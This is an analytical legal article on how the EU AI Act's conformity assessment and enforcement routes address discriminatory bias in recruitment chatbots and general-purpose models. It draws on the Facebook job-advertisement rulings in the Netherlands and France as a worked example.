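A chatbot that only summarises CVs is harder to classify. A summary that rates an applicant's communication skills, as those in the experiment by Zollo and colleagues did, evaluates the person and is therefore probably profiling, even if the provider calls the task preparatory. A tool that copies degrees and employment dates into a table is more likely to qualify for the exemption.

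The profiling rule can also apply to software that looks for bias. One of the draft's examples is a tool that checks whether current recruitment decisions depart from earlier ones. Such a tool could qualify for the exemption under the third condition, but this one also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which counts as profiling and disqualifies it.

No outside body approves an exemption. The provider writes down its reasons before the system goes on sale and registers the system in an EU database. In July 2026 the European Union reduced the information required for registration, but the provider must still document its reasoning and show it to national authorities on request. An employer or equality body that consults the database can therefore see that a provider has claimed the exemption, but not the full argument for it. A market surveillance authority can later reclassify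 the system.

### Internal control

A conformity assessment covers all the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, of the Act. These include the bias duties in Article 10, so every assessment should deal with bias to some extent, whoever carries it out.

For all the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, Article 43(2) requires internal control, a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July amendment left this paragraph unchanged.

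Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

The CE marking on a recruitment chatbot will therefore mean that the provider has declared its own product compliant. An employer could easily mistake it for an independent certificate. A cautious provider may also choose to hire an auditor, because its customers are liable for discrimination. But the Act does not require an audit, and a favourable one would not replace internal control.

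Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, do not have to bring in an outside auditor either. Article 27 requires some of them to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but they carry out the assessment themselves. This requirement mainly covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers.

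### Assessment by a notified body

Under the alternative, set out in Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and then examines the AI system's technical documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can also obtain access to the model, including its parameters, if all other reasonable means prove insufficient.

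If the training data fall short, the notified body refuses the certificate and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and continues to audit the quality management system periodically. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years and can be extended only after a new assessment, whereas internal control has no comparable expiry date.

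With these powers, a notified body could run the counterfactual tests described in the previous section and check how the provider chose its fairness measures. It would still judge the system against the Act's requirements, which set no maximum gap between groups. Article 4a may also restrict its access to data, because it bars "other parties" from accessing sensitive data used to detect bias. Annex VII gives notified bodies access to data sets that may include such data, and the Act does not explain how the two provisions apply together.

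Among the uses in Annex III, only those in point 1 can require assessment by a notified body: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation according to sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. Under Article 43(1), a provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied either the harmonised standards in full or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if standards are late or don't adequately address fundamental rights.

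A notified body becomes compulsory in four situations:

- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has applied none of the harmonised standard, or only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has published a standard with a restriction. Only the restricted part then needs outside assessment.

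If the quality management standard were still the only one in December 2027, providers of new biometric systems would generally have to use a notified body. Each new standard makes internal control easier to choose, so finishing the standards, which the EU needs to make the Act workable, will probably reduce the number of outside assessments.

If the biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A public authority then assesses the system, rather than a company the provider has chosen.

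### AI in regulated products

A chatbot that helps doctors diagnose patients may be a medical device. Section A of Annex I covers medical devices, along with products such as toys and lifts. For these products, Article 43(3) keeps the assessment procedure in the existing product law and adds the AI Act's requirements. A notified body that examines a diagnostic chatbot must therefore also check whether the provider has looked for bias in its data.

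Some product laws allow manufacturers to assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. In July 2026 the European Union confirmed that manufacturers keep this option when a product contains high-risk AI, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements. A manufacturer may therefore be able to avoid third-party assessment by following standards, even though the product law's requirement for that assessment is part of what makes the AI high-risk under Article 6(1). If a system falls under both a Section A product law and Annex III, the product law's procedure applies.

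Two further provisions limit the Act's reach over products. Article 43 does not apply to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and, since July, machinery. For Section A products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply in full. The Commission could limit the bias rules in Article 10 this way, but only if the overall level of protection stays the same.

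### When a general chatbot becomes high-risk

Annex III does not mention chatbots, and a provider may sell one for almost any purpose. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, authorities should treat its intended purpose as including them. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. Any limits must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

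The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a demanding standard. Many providers expressly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public administration.

A provider that never mentions recruitment could challenge the presumption by arguing that the draft turns a foreseeable use into an intended one. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. The Commission would probably answer that a company offering a chatbot for every kind of office work has specified recruitment too. The challenge is much weaker for a provider whose website shows the chatbot comparing candidates, because the Act's definition expressly covers uses specified in promotional material.

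For most chatbots, the dispute does not affect who carries out the assessment. A general chatbot that is high-risk because recruiters may use it goes through internal control, like any other recruitment tool. But if a general chatbot can infer emotions from a speaker's voice and its provider does not exclude that use, the Commission's reasoning would seem to bring it under point 1 of Annex III, and a notified body might then assess it. Providers will probably exclude emotion recognition explicitly.

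### When someone else becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's obligations to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turns a general chatbot into its own CV-screening tool has changed the chatbot's purpose in this way, so it must carry out the conformity assessment, again by internal control.

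The original provider must help the employer, for instance by describing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This statement also helps keep the provider's chatbot out of the high-risk category. If the provider has made it, the employer may have to declare a system compliant without the evidence it needs. The employer might instead rely on the written agreement with suppliers that Article 25(4) requires, but the Act does not say how that rule relates to the exception.

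It is also unclear how much an employer must do to change a chatbot's intended purpose. A recruiter might paste twenty CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask it to rank them, even though the provider forbids this throughout its documentation. The employer has to assess the chatbot if this counts as changing its purpose, but otherwise nobody has to. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

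### Changes and older systems

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

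Suppose the recruitment company replaces the language model in its chatbot. The new model could rank the same CVs quite differently, which is a strong reason to test for bias again. If the company's first assessment said that it would update the model every year, it could argue that the replacement was planned. An authority could answer that nobody can plan for the behaviour of a model that does not yet exist. Even if a new assessment were required, it would follow the same procedure as the first, so the chatbot would undergo internal control again. A substantial modification brings in an outside auditor only if the modified system is of a type that needs one.

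Article 111(2) exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. The draft guidelines give a cut-off date of 2 August 2026, but the European Union has since tied the exemption to the postponed application dates. An emotion recognition system that goes on sale in autumn 2027 can therefore avoid the notified body that an identical system would need if it went on sale a few months later.

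The Act does not define a "significant" change in design or explain whether it differs from a substantial modification. If regulators treat the two as equivalent, a provider that plans its updates carefully could perhaps keep an old system outside the rules for years. But the definition of substantial modification does not fit older systems well, because they have no initial conformity assessment in which to record those plans.

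### Assessments arranged by the AI Office

The new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the third-party assessment of some high-risk systems before they go on sale. It applies to systems that need such an assessment under Article 43 and are under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. Systems under its exclusive supervision include those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine and those built by the developer of the model they use.

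Notified bodies, rather than the AI Office, will normally do the testing. The European Union requires the Commission to entrust the work to them, and they act on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task from a notified body that performs it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. The new paragraph appears to let the Commission choose the notified body, whereas under Article 43(1) the provider may choose any notified body.

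Article 75(1e) doesn't extend outside assessment to any new type of system. The AI Office supervises a company that builds a recruitment chatbot on its own language model, but the chatbot still goes through internal control. Since national authorities continue to supervise most AI in regulated products, the new procedure will mainly affect biometric systems made by the developers of large models.

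### One model, four products

Suppose a company develops a language model that accepts text and speech, and four software companies each build a product on it. All four products go on sale in 2028 and could inherit the same biases from the model.

The first product writes marketing copy. Even if its adverts are full of stereotypes, the Act requires no conformity assessment, because writing adverts is not a use listed in Annex III. Point 4 of the annex covers placing targeted job advertisements, so if the company added a feature that decides who sees a vacancy, the product would become high-risk and need a conformity assessment by internal control.

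The second product ranks CVs. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, confirms that the guidelines list tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. The exemption does not apply because ranking applicants is profiling. The provider assesses the product itself through internal control, and no outsider has to examine it, even though it may affect thousands of applicants.

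The third product detects anger or distress in customer calls. It is high-risk under point 1 if it analyses the caller's voice, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which include characteristics of the voice. The European Commission does not regard typed text as biometric data, so a product that reads only a transcript of the call would presumably fall outside the definition. A product that analyses voice needs a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and opts for internal control. The provider must also ensure that the product does not infer the call-centre employee's emotions, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

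The fourth is a general chatbot whose advertising shows recruiters how to compare candidates. On the Commission's reading, it is high-risk even if the terms of service forbid recruitment, but no notified body is involved at any point. The provider must either carry out internal control for the whole product, or remove recruitment from its advertising and consistently exclude that use elsewhere. If an employer then adapts the chatbot for hiring, the employer takes over the provider's duties.

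| Product | High-risk? | Conformity assessment | Must an outsider look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy | No | None | No |
| CV ranking | Yes, Annex III point 4 | Internal control | No |
| Emotion recognition from callers' voices | Yes, Annex III point 1 | Notified body, or internal control if standards or common specifications are fully applied | Yes, unless the provider qualifies for internal control and chooses it |
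| General chatbot advertised to recruiters | Yes, on the Commission's draft reading | Internal control | No |

If the model's developer also sold the voice product, the AI Office would arrange any outside assessment. The other three answers would stay the same.

### The power to extend outside assessment

The Commission can require an outside auditor for CV ranking without a new law. Article 43(6) empowers it to adopt a delegated act, a legal measure that amends specified parts of the Act, to bring the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III under Annex VII "or parts thereof". It could, for example, leave most of the assessment to the provider and require a notified body only to examine the data and test for bias. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the measure by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period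 by another three.

Before using the power, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Neither condition will be easy to satisfy soon. Providers do not have to carry out internal control for Annex III systems until December 2027, so evidence about its effectiveness will probably not be available before 2028. The power runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

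Capacity is a circular problem because organisations have little reason to train staff to assess recruitment software while no provider has to use their services. The July amendment makes this harder to resolve. Its new Annex XIV lists the types of system for which a member state can designate a notified body, and it covers regulated products and the three biometric uses but not recruitment, education or credit. The Commission would probably also have to amend that list before a notified body could assess a CV-ranking tool under the Act.

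## What can evidence of biased output set in motion?

Test results that suggest discrimination can lead to an official evaluation, a demand for the provider's documents, a technical test or a court case. None of these automatically leads to an independent audit. Suppose an applicant with a Turkish name suspects that she was denied an interview because of a CV-ranking tool. An NGO buys access to the tool and runs a counterfactual test. As in the earlier example, the tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 CVs with German names and 240 of 1,000 with Turkish names.

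Their case is easiest to follow if it is set in 2028 and involves a tool that went on sale that year, which must therefore meet the high-risk rules. Those rules start to apply to recruitment software in December 2027, and several of the routes cannot be used for such software before then.

### Complaining to the regulator

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority if they have "grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act. An NGO can complain in its own name without finding a victim.

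Discrimination is not in itself an infringement of the Act, however, so the complaint should name a provision. The obvious choice is Article 10, which requires providers to look for bias and take appropriate measures against it. The NGO could argue that a provider that had looked properly would have found a gap of 6 percentage points. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline and gives the complainants no right to an investigation.

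Employees can also complain, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to them. Their evidence may be more direct than test results. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) reports that former employees of a start-up in Alsace accuse it of using AI to develop recruitment software that discriminates against women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies this. If a whistleblower had a written instruction to exclude such applicants, an authority would have little need for statistics to justify an investigation.

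### The authority's evaluation

If the complaint gives the authority "sufficient reason to consider" that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the tool against all the Act's requirements. It must also inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The Act takes its concept of risk from EU product law, where it means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The NGO therefore has to show only that the tool can put people at a disadvantage, even if it hasn't yet done so.

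Unlike the NGO, the authority has full access under Article 74 to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as it needs them. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess conformity and tests based on the data and documents have not been enough. If the software company uses another developer's language model and the authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, the authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

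If the tool breaches the Act, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. That is a short time to retrain a model, so the provider may have to switch off the ranking while it works on a fix. If the provider fails to act, the authority must restrict or ban the tool on the national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure stands if nobody objects within three months.

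The authority might instead find that the provider has followed every rule. For example, a company that set its own minimum impact ratio at 0.75 would pass with the NGO's figure of 0.80. Article 82 allows the authority to require changes even to a compliant high-risk system if it presents a risk to fundamental rights. The authority must first consult the relevant fundamental-rights body, and the Commission then reviews the measure. This is probably the Act's best remedy against a provider that sets itself a lenient threshold.

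### Disputing an exemption

A provider may have declared that its recruitment tool is not high-risk because it only prepares the recruiter's decision. Under Article 80, an authority that has "sufficient reason to consider" the tool high-risk must evaluate whether it is.

This route depends on evidence of what the tool does, regardless of whom it disfavours. A screenshot of a ranked list of applicants could be enough, because ranking applicants is profiling, which rules out the exemption. The NGO's 2,000 test results would help mainly by showing that the tool evaluates people.

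If the authority reclassifies the tool as high-risk, the provider must make it comply with the high-risk rules. The provider faces a fine if it fails to do so, or if it misclassified the tool to avoid those rules. Authorities can also search the EU database for doubtful exemptions without waiting for a complaint.

### When the provider must report itself

The NGO could also send its results to the provider, which might then have to report a serious incident under Article 73. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents to include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Unlawful discrimination fits the last category, which every provider subject to Article 73 must report. Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, as with medical devices, providers have to report only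 that category under Article 73.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the employer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement, which broadly means one that harms people in several member states, as a popular recruitment tool easily could.

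After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before changing the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for generative systems because a routine model update could remove both the disparity and the evidence of it. The market surveillance authority must notify the fundamental-rights bodies and take appropriate measures within seven days.

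This route is weak because the provider decides whether an infringement has occurred. The NGO's CVs are invented, so the provider can argue that nobody has suffered discrimination yet. It can also argue that only a court can decide whether an employer's use of the tool was unlawful. By reporting the incident, the provider would come close to admitting that its customers are liable. Providers will therefore probably report few cases of discrimination before a court or equality body has ruled on them.

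### What an equality body can demand

In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for equality bodies, Mittelstadt (2024) identifies two rights in Article 77: access to documentation and, if that is insufficient, technical testing. He considers them especially important because the Act relies mainly on self-assessment, which is weaker oversight than outside assessment.

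In July 2026 the European Union changed how the first right works. Under the original text, an equality body could request documents itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It now has to request them from that authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or employer without undue delay. The equality body therefore depends on an authority that may have other priorities, but a provider will find it harder to ignore a regulator that can take its product off the market. The amendment also removed the restriction to the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the right now covers documents kept under the Act about other AI systems too.

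An equality body can request documentation under Article 77 without suspecting anyone of an infringement. It must need the documentation to fulfil its mandate, and its government must have put it on the national list of bodies with Article 77 powers. Ireland's list has nine authorities.

In the applicant's case, the documents might show that the provider found no significant difference but tested only 100 CVs per set, too few to settle the question. The equality body could then submit a reasoned request for technical testing under Article 77(3). The market surveillance authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body.

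This route is the closest the Act comes to a compulsory bias audit, because a body that specialises in discrimination can have the tool itself tested. But the right to testing applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act does not specify who runs the test. Confidentiality rules cover what the equality body receives, so the applicant and the NGO may never see the documents.

### When the AI Office takes the case

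If the provider's group also developed the underlying language model, the AI Office handles the complaint instead of the national authority. There are exceptions, for example for regulated products, critical infrastructure, and systems that banks or the police provide, but not for recruitment. National authorities remain responsible for the employer unless it belongs to the same group as the provider.

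Article 75a lets the AI Office open an investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" non-compliance. The NGO can complain to the AI Office under Article 85, and the Office can use its powers in response even before formally opening an investigation. However, it has more discretion than a national authority, because it "may" investigate, while a national authority "shall" evaluate a system under Article 79 once it has sufficient reason. Whether a company builds its recruitment tool on its own model or someone else's could therefore affect whether anyone has to look into the NGO's results.

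A national authority that receives the complaint can put more pressure on the AI Office. Under Article 75(2a), the authority can ask the AI Office to assess the matter if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" an infringement. The request must name the company and the provisions at issue, and set out the facts and the grounds for suspicion, including any harm. The AI Office must take the utmost account of the request. Within four months, it must either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not. The investigation itself has no deadline, and an NGO that complains directly has no right to an answer within four months.

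Article 75a(2) separately allows a national authority to send a request on a lower threshold, "reason to suspect" non-compliance. The sentence allowing this includes neither the four-month deadline nor the list of required contents. The Act does not explain how the two provisions relate, so an authority that wants a timely answer should meet the higher threshold.

The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, and order a company to give access to its system and explain how it works. It can also order the company to preserve data, which could stop the company from deleting the rankings of real applicants. The Office may appoint outside auditors to help, but does not have to.

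The investigation can end in three ways:

- The AI Office closes the case because it finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance.
- It accepts commitments under Article 75b, such as a promise to correct the ranking and test it regularly, and makes them binding.
- It adopts a decision of non-compliance under Article 75c, after sending the company its preliminary findings. It can then order corrections and impose a fine.

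The AI Office can also enforce its orders with periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. It must publish decisions of the second and third kind. Commitments may get the tool fixed faster than a full investigation would, but they leave the applicant without an official finding that the provider broke the rules.

### How much evidence is enough

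The Act does not define its evidential thresholds. The wording in the table comes from Osborne Clarke's reproduction of the Act. The last column is an interpretation, because courts have had almost no opportunity to rule on these phrases.

| Provision | Threshold | What the evidence must concern | What follows | What would probably be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | "grounds to consider" | An infringement of the Act | The authority takes the complaint into account | One clearly described test, or an employee's credible account |
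| Article 79 | "sufficient reason to consider" | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | The national authority must evaluate the system | A documented test with a gap that chance does not easily explain |
| Article 80 | "sufficient reason to consider" | A high-risk system that its provider has exempted | The national authority must evaluate the classification | Screenshots, instructions or advertising that show the system ranking people |
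| Article 75a(2) | "reasonable grounds to suspect" | Non-compliance with the Act | The AI Office may open an investigation | A documented test and an explanation of which duty the provider probably breached |
| Article 75(2a) | "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" | An infringement of the Act | The AI Office must reply within four months | A test that the national authority has checked or repeated, with a legal analysis and a description of the harm |

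Under Article 79 the authority must consider that a risk exists, while the AI Office must suspect that a company has broken a rule. Suspicion normally requires less certainty, but here a risk is easier to show than a breach. The NGO's result is strong evidence of a risk because the names were the only systematic difference between the two sets of CVs. It is weaker evidence of an infringement of Article 10, since the provider may have searched diligently for bias and still missed this gap.

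The phrase "well-founded and sufficient" suggests that a national authority should check the NGO's report before forwarding it, probably by examining how the NGO assigned the names, asking the provider for its own results and, if possible, rerunning the test. None of the thresholds requires proof of discrimination, because the investigation is meant to establish whether it took place.

If the NGO had found the same rates with only 100 CVs per set, the result alone would hardly give an authority sufficient reason to act. It could still prompt an equality body to request the provider's documents, because Article 77 requires no suspicion. The applicant's rejection alone might meet the threshold for a complaint, but no other, because every selection process rejects people.

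### What works before December 2027

The enforcement provisions already apply, but they have little to enforce against recruitment software while the high-risk requirements and the classification rules in Article 6 do not. For a CV-ranking tool, the position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Route | Does it work today? |
|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 85) | Yes, but only about rules that already apply |
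| Risk evaluation (Article 79) | In part; the authority cannot yet enforce the bias requirements in Article 10 |
| Challenge to an exemption (Article 80) | No, because Article 6(3) does not apply yet |
| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | In practice no, because it presupposes a high-risk system |
| Equality body's request for documents (Article 77) | Yes, but the provider does not yet have to produce the most useful ones |
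| Equality body's request for testing (Article 77) | In practice no, because it presupposes a high-risk system |
| AI Office investigation (Article 75a) | Yes, but only into rules that already apply |
| Claim under equality law | Yes |

A complaint could succeed today if the tool used a banned practice, such as deducing applicants' race from their faces. A gap in results between applicants with German and Turkish names is not a banned practice, so for now the applicant has to rely mainly on equality law. The same may be true after December 2027 if the tool is covered by the exemption for older systems.

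### How the burden of proof shifts

In a discrimination claim, the applicant need only establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. This rule appears in Article 8 of Directive 2000/43 for racial and ethnic origin, Article 10 of Directive 2000/78 for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, and Article 19 of Directive 2006/54 for sex.

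The applicant would need to show that the tool tends to rank Turkish names lower, which the NGO's test could establish, and that the employer used the tool to select candidates. For the second point, Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle her to an explanation from the employer of the tool's role in the decision, if the tool is high-risk and the decision significantly affected her.

The GDPR already gives people some rights to information about fully automated decisions. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted such decisions broadly, so that a credit score counts as one if the lender draws strongly on it. Napolitano cites SCHUFA as a case that arose only because someone challenged a refusal of credit. The court's reasoning might also apply to an employer that follows a ranking without much thought.

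The Court of Justice has also ruled on employers who disclose little. In Danfoss (1989), it held that if an employer's pay system is completely opaque and a female worker shows that women's average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In Meister (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whom the employer had hired, but that a national court could consider the employer's refusal to tell her when deciding whether to presume discrimination. Neither case involved AI, but an employer that cannot explain its ranking tool is in a similar position.

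Once the burden of proof has shifted, the employer could show that a recruiter read every application without seeing the ranking. It could also submit the applicant's CV repeatedly under a German name and show that her position does not improve. That test requires the version of the tool that produced the ranking and the original records, which the provider may hold. An employer that cannot obtain them may lose because it cannot rebut the presumption, so it has good reason to secure access in its contract with the provider.

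An individual rarely has the money or data for an algorithmic discrimination case. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, a Dutch law-journal article, examines how collective action can help prove such discrimination at work, and when workers' organisations can sue. A trade union could, for example, compare the results of many people who applied to the same employer.

The rule does not apply in criminal proceedings, and member states need not apply it where the court or another competent body investigates the facts itself. It also does not govern enforcement of the AI Act. From December 2027, Article 16 of the Act will partly make up for this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

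### The Facebook job advertisements

Two equality bodies have applied these principles to an algorithm, after tests by the campaign group Global Witness. The algorithm chose which Facebook users saw a job advertisement but did not write the text, so it was not generative.

In 2022 and 2023 Global Witness paid Facebook to show real job advertisements in several countries. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, explains that the advertisements came from the recruitment site Indeed and used gender-neutral pictures and wording. Global Witness did not ask Facebook to target men or women, and it attributes the skew to the platform's own system for optimising delivery. Its British figures were:

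| Job advertised | Main audience |
|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Psychologist | 77% women |
| Pilot | 75% men |

Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93 per cent of the audience for preschool teaching jobs and 6 per cent of the audience for mechanics' jobs. For the countries combined, MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* puts the audience at 90.9 per cent men for stereotypically male jobs and 78.6 per cent women for stereotypically female ones.

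Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which decided on 18 February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated on grounds of gender. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, an account by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the research established a presumption of discrimination. This shifted the burden of proof to Meta, which failed to rebut the presumption. The institute also found that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm promoted stereotypes and to counteract them, and had not shown that it did so.

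According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm and did not refute the argument that this could promote stereotyping. The institute reasoned that an algorithm that learns from users' clicks can reinforce existing patterns if nobody monitors it. The same argument could apply to the provider of a CV-ranking tool that learns from past hiring decisions.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system treated users differently because of their gender and that this was indirect discrimination based on sex (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory, and gave Meta three months to report on its measures. A Meta spokesperson said, "We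 disagree with this decision and are assessing our options" (NDTV, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

Meta had argued before the French body that its algorithm tries to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. The comparison has some force, because an advertiser gains little from showing a vacancy to people who will ignore it. But a sports brand does not control access to jobs, and women who rarely see mechanics' vacancies have few chances to show interest in them. Meta also said, in an earlier statement that MediaLaws quotes, that it does not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender, but the skew in these tests appeared without such targeting.

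Global Witness did not need access to Meta's code, data or staff. Its test was less rigorous than the one on the CV-ranking tool because it did not hold everything except gender constant, so differences in men's and women's behaviour on Facebook may explain part of the gap. The results were still enough to require an answer from Meta, and in the Dutch case that answer was inadequate.

This route also has limits. About two years passed between the tests and the first decision. The Dutch institute's rulings are not legally binding, and the French body issued only a recommendation, so the complainants might still have to go to court to force Meta to change its system.

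Because Facebook is a very large online platform, a complaint under the AI Act would go to the AI Office rather than to a Dutch or French market surveillance authority. But Meta's system was in use long before December 2027, so it may be exempt from the high-risk rules as an older system.

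## Do outsiders test general-purpose models for discrimination?

The AI Act does not require the provider of a general-purpose model to have an outsider test it for discrimination. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code commits its signatories to using outside evaluators for those risks. Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether discrimination is one of them, and the code largely leaves the decision to the provider. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to arrange its own tests of a model.

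Because products can inherit a model's biases, each software company that builds on an untested model has to discover any fault separately.

### What every provider must document

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation must describe the methods used to detect identifiable biases in the data, "where applicable". This is a record-keeping duty, and a provider that has used no such method could presumably say so.

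The information a model's provider gives other companies must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The maker of a recruitment chatbot could argue that the provider must disclose a known bias against some applicants as a limitation, but this argument is harder to make if the provider has never looked for such a bias.

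Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A software company that builds on a small open model may therefore receive no information about bias, although anyone can download and test the model.

### The threshold for systemic risk

Stricter duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

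Engineers commonly estimate this figure as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would just exceed the threshold at 1.02 × 10²⁵. A model with 7 billion parameters, the size of the largest in the CV experiment by Zollo and colleagues, would reach about 7 per cent of the threshold if trained on the same text. The threshold is a proxy for capability and does not indicate how much a model discriminates.

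Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The article does not mention outside evaluators, and Annex XI refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing", so the provider's own staff can run the evaluations.

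Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice. Those that don't must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Independent experts drafted its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. The chapter's chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

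### Where discrimination falls in the code

Recital 110 of the Act lists systemic risks that models can cause, including "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". It also mentions the spread of discriminatory content. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.

Signatories of the code must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
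- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

Discrimination is not on this list, but it appears elsewhere in the chapter:

| Part of the chapter | Wording | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation, one of the four risks | "exploitation based on protected characteristics" | Always assess manipulation, which could have this effect |
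| Examples of risks to fundamental rights and other interests | "non-discrimination" | Draw on it when listing possible systemic risks |
| Possible sources of systemic risk | "discriminatory bias" | Take it into account when analysing the listed risks |
| Serious incidents | Infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Report within 15 days of learning that the model was involved |

A signatory must consider discrimination but can decide that it is not a systemic risk of its model. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The signatory must describe this process in a report to the AI Office, which can question the reasoning. The public receives at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

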